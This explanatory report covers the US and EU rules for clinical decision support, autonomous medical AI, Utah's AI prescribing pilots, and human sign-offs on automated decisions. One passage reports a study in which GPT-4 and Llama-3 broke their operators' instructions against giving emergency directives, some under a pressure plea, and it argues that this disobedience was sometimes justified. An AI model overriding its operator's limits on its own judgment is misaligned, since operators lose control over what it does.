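Clinical decision support software gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. In the United States, makers of some of this software can avoid device regulation if, among other things, they help the professional check its reasoning. The SAE levels put no such condition on a Level 2 car, whose driver has to supervise no matter how hard the car makes that.

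If medical software counts as a device, its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

### The four criteria

Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exemption. In slightly simpler words, the maker must intend it to:

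1. leave alone medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, and signals or patterns from systems that take measurements from the body;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

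Similar products can be regulated differently because of the data they use. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force, treats one blood glucose result as medical information but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. Software that analyses a mammogram is also a device, while software that works from the radiologist's written report may be exempt. The exemption never covers software that makes recommendations to patients.

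The independent-review criterion serves the same purpose as having a driver watch the road, which is to let a person check what the system does. A driver can see the road without the car's help, but a doctor who reads that drug A is the best choice can't judge that advice without knowing what it is based on. The FDA therefore recommends that makers explain in plain language which data the software uses, how they developed the algorithm and how it performed in studies. It also recommends that the software point out anything missing from the patient's record.

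The criterion has two limits. It concerns what the maker enables the doctor to do, so the classification stays the same even if a doctor accepts every recommendation unread. It also sets no minimum accuracy, so software could still qualify if its maker honestly reported mediocre study results.

### Two lists of drugs

Two of the FDA's examples show how much a program's classification depends on independent review. One program ranks approved cancer drugs for a patient, and the other ranks approved depression treatments. Both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. The FDA classifies only the depression program as a device, even though both are for professionals who have time to think and both show which parts of the patient's record they use.

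The difference is what the doctor can see. The cancer program provides the full report of each study, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings on each drug's label. The depression program leaves these out. Its maker could probably get it treated as advice instead of a device by adding them, without changing the ranking.

That would be a correct use of the category, because the law is meant to have makers give doctors this information. Any gain in patient safety depends on whether a psychiatrist with fifteen minutes per appointment opens the reports.

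A third example suggests that a maker can't meet the criterion with a few general sentences about its software. In this example, a program proposes follow-up options after a mammogram report. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, named its intended users and summarised its performance. The FDA still classes it as a device because the doctor can't tell which information a recommendation was based on or whether the training cases resembled the patient.

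### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA has changed how it interprets the four criteria, which Congress has left unchanged since 2016. In January 2026, the agency replaced its previous guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022).

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a single recommendation | Device | Device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
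| Risk score for a specific disease | Device | Same as for a single recommendation, where a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Software for time-critical decisions | Device, because it fails both the recommendation and independent-review criteria | Device, because it fails the independent-review criterion |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single answer, and under time pressure | More likely under time pressure, with no mention of single answers |

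The change on time-critical decisions is mostly editorial, since this software remains a device either way. The change on automation bias matters more. In 2022, the FDA's main reason for regulating single recommendations was that a doctor who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. The 2026 guidance omits that reasoning without explaining why. The only research it cites on automation bias is a 2004 paper that the 2022 guidance also cited.

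In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists who followed wrong AI ratings saw a single rating for each mammogram, which fits the FDA's earlier worry. But the experiment didn't test a list, so it can't show whether one would have helped.

Two similar cancer examples were also classified differently in 2022 and 2026. In 2022, software that used a diagnosis and biopsy result to identify a specific approved chemotherapy drug was a device. In 2026, software that uses the same information to tell a doctor that the patient belongs to the group for which the FDA approved a chemotherapy drug can be exempt. If only one drug fits the patient, both programs might display the same drug name.

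### What enforcement discretion changes

When software gives a single recommendation, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce rules that still legally apply. One of its examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The program is legally a device because it gives a single output, but its maker can sell it without going through the FDA.

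If the same program predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, the FDA will enforce the rules. At a town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials explained that a doctor who gets that prediction doesn't have time to consider the basis for it, so the program also fails the independent-review criterion. They added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours might still pass.

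The maker of the long-term heart program has a weaker legal position than the maker of the cancer-drug list, though neither needs clearance. Congress exempted the list, and the health secretary can bring an exempt function back under regulation only after giving notice, taking comments, and finding that the function would probably have serious health consequences. The heart program depends on FDA guidance, which creates no rights and doesn't bind the agency. The FDA issued the 2026 version without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review, and could presumably tighten it just as quickly.

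The policy also relies on the maker to decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate. Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Often a doctor could reasonably choose between several antibiotics, and software that recommended only one of them would then fall outside the policy. A maker that wrongly believes its software qualifies won't ask for a review before sale, which might have caught the mistake.

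### The sepsis alarm

Software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sounds an alarm is a device under both versions of the guidance. It gives a specific diagnosis, and the doctor has little time to check it. The best-known example, which predates both versions, is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model without any FDA review of how well it worked.

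In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. They applied it to 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert level they studied, it missed 67% of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. An alarm helps most when doctors have not given antibiotics promptly, and the model caught just 183 such cases.

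Epic objected that the evaluation left out the adjustments hospitals make before using the model. This omission could explain some of the gap, but each hospital would then have to find out how well its own version worked.

The misses also show a weakness in relying on independent review. A doctor can question an alert but has nothing to review when the software issues none. Explaining every alert in full would not have told doctors at the bedside about the 1,709 cases the model missed. Finding those cases required comparing the model's output with what happened to thousands of patients.

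### Padding the list and stretching the deadline

Under the 2022 guidance, a single recommendation made software a device, but a list of options didn't, even if the software ranked them. This gave developers an obvious way to avoid stricter regulation. If a program assigns 97% confidence to one antibiotic, its developer could add two poor alternatives below it and satisfy the recommendation criterion. A doctor inclined to trust the software would probably still choose the top one.

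At the webinar on the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a participant asked how many options a list needed. An official replied that the agency specified no number and that a list might have "a couple, a few" options or be lengthy. Another official said that some developers might adjust their products to qualify for the exemption, and the FDA seemed to regard this as a legitimate choice.

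Listing several drugs is often useful to a doctor, for example if the second drug suits a patient with a kidney problem and the software explains this. Adding drugs that no sensible doctor would choose is classification gaming, because it gives the doctor no real help in spotting a mistake. The FDA's rule could not easily distinguish the two kinds of list. The 2026 policy removes the reason to pad a list when only one option is appropriate.

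Language models might be particularly ill-suited to padding their answers with alternatives. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a test of 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard clinical cases. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly at listing the other conditions a doctor should consider. A rule that favours lists would push their makers towards the output doctors should trust least.

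Developers can also change a program's time frame. At the same webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke University said a developer could estimate how long a doctor needs to read the relevant literature, then build an algorithm that predicts further ahead than that. He asked whether the FDA had a cut-off in hours or days. It didn't, because the cut-off depends on the condition and the setting, but the FDA official warned developers to offer recommendations rather than alarms.

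Predicting further ahead can be an improvement, since a doctor with two days' warning has time to think. But "within 48 hours" also includes the next ten minutes. If most patients the software flags get worse within an hour or two, a longer window changes the label without giving doctors more time.

### Disclaimers and general chatbots

Several of the products that the FDA now leaves unregulated come with the condition that a health professional should review, revise and finalise the output. A developer can put that instruction on any screen, much as a carmaker can tell drivers to watch the road, but it protects patients only if the doctor has the time, the information and some reason to disagree.

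General chatbots rely on a broader disclaimer. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses health records that people upload to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. Because it advises patients, it can't use the exemption for clinical decision support. OpenAI instead says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which would keep it outside the definition of a device.

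The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an article by two Harvard students, argues that this isn't enough. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design, how the company distributes it and what the company knows about its customers. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, and the article treats the lack of guardrails against diagnosis as a design choice that shows the product's intended use.

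Missing guardrails alone are weak evidence that software is a medical device, since people also diagnose themselves with search engines, and few would call those devices. The uploaded records are better evidence, because a product that applies medical knowledge to one person's test results is doing something close to what a doctor does, regardless of its terms of use. OpenAI can reply that explaining a result isn't diagnosing a disease, but a worried user will often want both in the same conversation.

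Chatbots have also largely stopped including medical disclaimers in their answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tested models from different years on medical questions and images. The share of language-model answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. A company can therefore disclaim medical use on its website while its product answers medical questions without any warning. The missing disclaimers may matter less than they seem to, because people learn to skip a warning they see every time.

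### Can a language model stay on the advice side?

A developer might try to keep a language model within the exemption by telling it the rules. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this with GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation and must not give specific directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked it about preventive care and about an emergency in each of five medical fields, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times, so each model answered 25 emergency requests.

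Both models ended up within the rules on preventive care. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so in 52% of its answers. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates. The researchers also tested a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do, although both models had often given device-like advice without one. With the plea and the shorter instructions, GPT-4 gave such advice in 80% of its answers and Llama-3 in 36%.

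The study used the 2022 guidance, but the emergency answers would probably still count as device-like under the 2026 version, because a doctor in an emergency has no time to review them independently. The models tested are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Weissman and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the models on a task their makers had not specified as an intended use.

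The models were sometimes right to disobey their instructions. GPT-4 told the user to give epinephrine for a severe allergic reaction and naloxone for an opioid overdose, both standard treatments that bystanders can give. A model that obeyed its instructions perfectly would have withheld that help. The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their own selection of answers includes Llama-3 recommending aspirin for a stroke. That is hard to reconcile with their judgment, because doctors first have to rule out bleeding in the brain.

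Good advice from a model also doesn't guarantee a good decision by the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios using either a chatbot or another source of their choice. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using other sources. A regulator that tested only the software would have missed the gap between the models' performance alone and that of the people using them.

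FDA officials said in March 2026 that software built on a language model can still qualify for the exemption from device regulation if it lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that generative models can't really make that review possible. The explanation a model writes is another output, not a record of how it reached its answer. Its citations may be invented, or they may be real but fail to support the claim.

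The point about explanations probably relies on too strict a standard. A human specialist's stated reasons aren't a full record of their thinking either, and a doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline without knowing how the model produced it. The problem with citations is more serious, because a doctor who has to open every source to check that it supports the advice may save no time by using the software. The FDA has since cleared a device that IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM medical device* describes as the first built on a language model, but a physician, not the model, sets its insulin-dosing instructions.

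### Developers and their critics

Developers' best argument against the 2022 guidance is the wording of the law. Congress exempted software that provides recommendations to a health professional and set no minimum number of options. A single recommendation fits that wording, and a doctor can still reject it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that the statute arguably didn't support. The law firm Frier Levitt describes a related complaint that the rule made developers add artificial choices.

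In January 2025 the FDA rejected a formal petition against the guidance and defended positions that it loosened a year later, according to the National Law Review. The agency had a reasonable case in 2022, because software that issues a single instruction can replace a doctor's judgment in practice. But the rule was a poor way to prevent this, since a developer could satisfy it by adding options nobody would choose.

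Lawyers and critics disagree about how much the 2026 guidance changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a critical blog post, says they meaningfully expand what software can do without oversight, provided that the maker presents it as support, avoids urgent uses and explains it well enough. The second view seems closer to the truth for risk scores, because the FDA no longer enforces its requirements for them as a group wherever a single score is clinically appropriate. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, the researcher Lotter accepts that there are benefits to weigh but warns that a risk calculator could contain a bug, or that a doctor might miss a wrong recommendation.

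In European law, by contrast, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is by default a device in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The cancer-drug list that is exempt in the United States would probably need approval in Europe. But European law also relies on the maker's stated purpose, while the software's real influence depends on how doctors behave.

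The FDA collects little evidence about that behaviour. It says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the independent-review criterion. At the March town hall, officials had no specific recommendation when asked what kind of test would suffice, but they said the agency might request results if it doubted a product's status. One option would be to plant errors in the software's recommendations and count how many the doctors catch, as researchers did with ChatGPT's advice in the trial in Pakistan.

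## What happens when medical software is allowed to decide alone?

Developers who use the decision-support exemption avoid device regulation by leaving each decision to a doctor. The software IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Its maker instead asked the FDA to let clinics act on results that no eye specialist had checked, and the FDA agreed in April 2018. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had approved in any medical specialty.

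### An eye test without an eye specialist

A trained staff member at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's retinas. The software then recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or a repeat test in a year.

The study behind the FDA's decision, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of their eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images for comparison. By the centre's grading, 198 participants (23.8%) had more than mild retinopathy or a related swelling of the retina.

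IDx-DR found 87.2% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The researchers had set thresholds of 85% and 82.5% in advance. The first result passed narrowly, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%.

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 similar patients and gets usable photographs of all of them. About 238 have the disease, and the software refers 208 of them and misses 30. It also refers about 71 healthy people. So about three in four referrals are correct, and about 4% of the patients it clears have the disease. That is a good result for people who would otherwise have had no eye examination, but a worse one for someone who skips a specialist appointment because the software cleared them.

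The accuracy also depends on how doctors define the disease. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch test in which a later version of IDx-DR found 91% of cases needing referral under one grading standard and 68% under another.

The FDA authorised the software only for people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. In its 2018 announcement, the agency told clinics not to use the software on pregnant patients, whose retinopathy can worsen quickly, or on people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. These limits resemble a car's operational design domain, but the clinic has to enforce most of them, rather than the maker.

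### Why the heavier category paid

A car already has a driver, at no cost to the carmaker, but most primary care clinics have no eye specialist. If a specialist had to confirm every result, the clinic would still have to send the photographs away, which it could do without the software. Most of IDx-DR's value to a clinic therefore came from its autonomy. Mercedes's Level 3 system gave its customers a much smaller benefit, which was being able to watch a film in slow traffic.

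The heavier category can pay in cars too. Waymo accepted it because a taxi with no driver saves a driver's wages.

IDx-DR was also much easier to test than a car. It checks a few photographs for one disease, so a trial with 900 people was enough to estimate how often it is wrong. A car has to handle far more varied situations. If the photographs are unusable, the clinic can refer the patient, and nobody has to take over within ten seconds.

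*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that the manufacturer, not the clinician, assumes liability by contract, but calls this arrangement exceptional. A known error rate makes liability easier to price, which may be partly why the manufacturer accepted it. A contract like this doesn't necessarily protect a clinic that ignores a referral or tests someone outside the authorised group.

The maker also benefited from a billing code that clinics could use to charge for the software's analysis. US doctors bill insurers using CPT codes, which a panel convened by the American Medical Association maintains. Since 2021, code 92229 has covered retinal imaging with autonomous analysis at the point of care. A code doesn't guarantee payment, but it gives insurers a defined service to pay for.

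### The American Medical Association's categories

The panel words the codes using its own scale for medical AI. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* classifies software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and divides autonomous software into three levels. The table puts the definitions in simpler words.

| Category | What the software produces | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
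| Assistive | Relevant data, with no score or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A score, index or classification that adds something to the data | Uses it to reach a conclusion |
| Autonomous, Level I | A conclusion and a recommended diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Autonomous, Level II | A conclusion and an action it is about to take | Has a reasonable chance to stop the action first |
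| Autonomous, Level III | A conclusion and an action that starts automatically | Reviews how the treatment is going and can intervene |

A mammogram program that marked a suspicious area would be assistive, and one that produced a validated risk score would be augmentative. A program that concluded by itself that the patient needed a biopsy would be autonomous.

"Autonomous" has a broader meaning here than in most car laws. At Level I, nothing happens until a doctor agrees, so some Level I software might count as exempt advice under the FDA's rules. IDx-DR probably belongs at Level I too, because a clinician has to make the referral it recommends. The step from Level I to Level II matches the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's undersea scale.

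The panel revised the definitions in May 2026. The earlier version, the American Medical Association's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, described Level II software as starting an option with an "alert/opportunity for override", but didn't specify whether the chance to object came before the action took effect. The new version specifies this and adds that doctors will typically oversee Level III software across many interventions.

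A carmaker can avoid permits by claiming less autonomy, but under this scale a medical software company might claim more to get its own billing code. The new text prevents some of this. Software that only adds, averages or measures its inputs doesn't qualify as augmentative, and the classification depends on the output and its role in care, not on what the maker intended.

Classifying software by its output can give a different result from classifying it by its label. In *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021), Lyell and colleagues examined 49 machine-learning devices that the FDA had approved for clinicians by early 2020. They judged that 23 were assistive, 12 produced information autonomously and 14 made decisions autonomously. One type in the last group moves scans with signs of a stroke up a radiologist's queue. Its maker can fairly call it an aid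 because the radiologist still reads every scan, but the software decides which patients wait.

Those figures are old, and later research hasn't clearly replaced them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the devices authorised in 2024, a record number. It analyses their approval routes, specialties and published performance data, but doesn't report how many make decisions.

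### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing software that could issue prescriptions without a doctor's approval. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive rules for companies that accept monitoring. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene.

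The first company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software checks pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. It then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

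The agreement reduces oversight in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no score it must reach to move to the next phase.

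Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

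In 1,000 requests, that would mean the software recommends 720 renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither doctor. The software would decline to renew the other 280, and doctors would consider about 87 of those decisions too cautious.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate the software's reliability. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed each renewal based on information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not know it was missing. Automation bias could also raise the agreement rate if the doctors saw the software's recommendation before making up their minds, so a fairer test would have them decide first.

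About three months after the pilot launched, nobody had reported a serious safety incident and the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

### Doctors' objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, similarly told Fortune (2026) that decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

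The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, when most renewals will go out before a doctor has seen them.

The state made a better argument in May. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the software with usual practice, in which a covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue with limited review. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. Software that asks every patient about side effects could improve on these practices.

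But the memorandum also agreed with the doctors that a patient's full history matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's renewals are for, and that the software doesn't reliably have that history. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list, and requiring recent laboratory results for some blood thinners and a diuretic. Yet it also says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The board's concern about the choice of drugs therefore seems justified.

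Doctronic's founders reply that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. They cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. Co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. If the same share applied to deaths, that would be 37,500 a year. But Pavelle includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a faster renewal doesn't make the drug cheaper. To prevent these deaths, the pilot would also have to reach people who would otherwise have gone without their medication, and the state hasn't yet measured whether it does.

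### Acne treatment in three stages

In October 2026 Utah let software from a second company, Nolla Health, start new treatments. Adults answer questions about their acne in the app, which scans their face from five angles and can produce a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

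Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, sets out the company's three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two licensed physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the software issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or an escalation. (Bruce describes the sampling as weekly.)

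To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the company can't reach the third before late December 2026.

The software can stay the same throughout, but in the AMA's terms it would go from Level I, where a doctor must accept each recommendation, to something close to Level III, where treatment starts automatically. The company needs results and the state's permission to make that move, and can't do it by rewriting its manual. This makes gaming the classification much harder than it is for a carmaker that assigns its own SAE level.

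The 95% target is still ambiguous about what counts as agreement. Doctronic's results would miss the target, at 91%, if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but would meet it, at 97%, if either doctor's approval were enough. Nolla's use of two reviewers could create the same ambiguity.

The safety target is suitable for acne creams, where serious harm should be rare and easy to notice, but would be weak for riskier drugs. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 500, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing no serious harm in the first 500 patients. The state would need far more patients to draw the same conclusion about a blood thinner as about an acne cream.

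Sampling can also miss mistakes. If the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. Patients would report some of the missed mistakes, such as a cream that caused a rash, but they might not recognise a more serious skin condition that the software had mistaken for acne.

### Who answers for a wrong prescription

IDx-DR's maker accepted liability by contract. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). But according to the May memorandum, the company stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who read those terms might reasonably have decided not to sue, even if the insurance would have covered the claim.

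The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) then addressed the problem in advance for Nolla by barring the company from using its terms to limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's output, and requiring it to submit those terms for review before launch.

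Banning disclaimers doesn't establish that a company is liable. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

Doctronic's prescription renewals can carry a doctor's name. Under its agreement with the company, the state won't discipline a doctor for unprofessional conduct if the doctor relied on the software, had no direct contact with the patient and did nothing except serve as the named prescriber. The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but a court would have to decide how responsible the doctor is for a decision that software made under the doctor's name.

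## Does a human sign-off take a decision outside the law?

A human sign-off is a person's formal approval of an output or action before it takes effect, such as a doctor's name on a prescription that software decided to renew. Employers and lenders also use sign-offs when software scores or ranks people. Their sign-offs can affect whether a law on automated decisions applies.

A hypothetical employer receives 200 applications for a job. Software ranks the résumés, and when a recruiter approves the ranking, the top ten applicants get interviews and the other 190 are rejected. She has approved every ranking for a year, which could mean that she clicks "approve" without opening a résumé or that she reads every résumé and agrees with the ranking.

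### Europe's rule on "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The preamble's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

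Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. A firm may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

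Europe's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2018 that a firm can't avoid these rules merely by having an employee click to approve a decision, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The recruiter who opens no résumés has the authority but considers only the ranking, so her approval probably doesn't count. The guidelines don't specify how much she would have to read.

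### The SCHUFA judgment

The CJEU dealt with a different way around Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

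The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The court saw a risk that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22. OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender that made the decision generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA maintained that it had decided nothing.

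The Court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this factual finding makes the score a decision. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, while another also studies their payslips and refuses 55%. The same score would probably count as a decision at the first bank but might not at the second. SCHUFA can fairly complain that its legal position then depends on how other companies behave, though it could require its customers to report how often they depart from its scores.

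Refusal rates are also imperfect evidence of who is deciding. If a score is very accurate, a bank that investigates every applicant may refuse nearly all the same people as one that investigates none. The judgment doesn't define meaningful human involvement, so it is little help in distinguishing the two banks, or the two kinds of recruiter.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states left the change out. As of June 2026, the omnibus had not changed Article 22. Negotiators had provisionally agreed on only the part of the package covering the EU's AI Act, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital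 Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

### How New York City narrowed its hiring law

New York City's wording seems to reach much further than "solely". New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144*, enforced since July 2023, covers software whose output an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Before using such a tool, the employer must have had it independently audited within the past year for differences in results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result, although discrimination laws still apply.

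Most ranking software assists recruiters, since employers buy it for that purpose. But the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase "substantially assist or replace" to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as by a person's judgment.

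The law covers the software if a recruiter gives its ranking 40% of the weight and experience and education 30% each, but not if she gives the ranking 33%, experience 34% and education 33%. The ranking probably reflects experience and education already, so the software may influence the decision by much more than 33%. Few recruiters assign percentages, which leaves the employer to describe how much the ranking counted.

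The narrower rule does spare an employer an annual audit for a score that plays a small part in its decisions. But the department still requires an audit when an employer uses software to screen résumés, even if a person later makes the final hiring decision.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered

Employers decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies to them, and software vendors don't have to get an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, notes that two employers could use identical software and have different legal duties if one gives the software's output more influence.

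For the study, 155 Cornell University students posed as job seekers in late 2023 and searched for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The researchers explain why nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use this kind of software, or might give its output too little weight for the law to apply. The city also lets employers send notices by post or email, and the students never submitted applications, so they couldn't have received any. But an employer might also be ignoring the law, or might have paid for an audit and hidden the result. The researchers call this uncertainty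 "null compliance".

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. All 23 may have been right. Another company said it used such software elsewhere but didn't use it for New York City jobs, in order to comply with the law. That isn't classification gaming, because the company no longer uses the software on the city's applicants.

There is some evidence that employers concealed audits. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. The published results also look suspiciously good. US regulators often suspect discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's, and only nine of 386 published ratios fell below that level. Employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them, since a rejected applicant could use the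 audit in a lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines. But this evidence doesn't show how many of the employers without published audits were hiding one.

### The state audit of the city's enforcement

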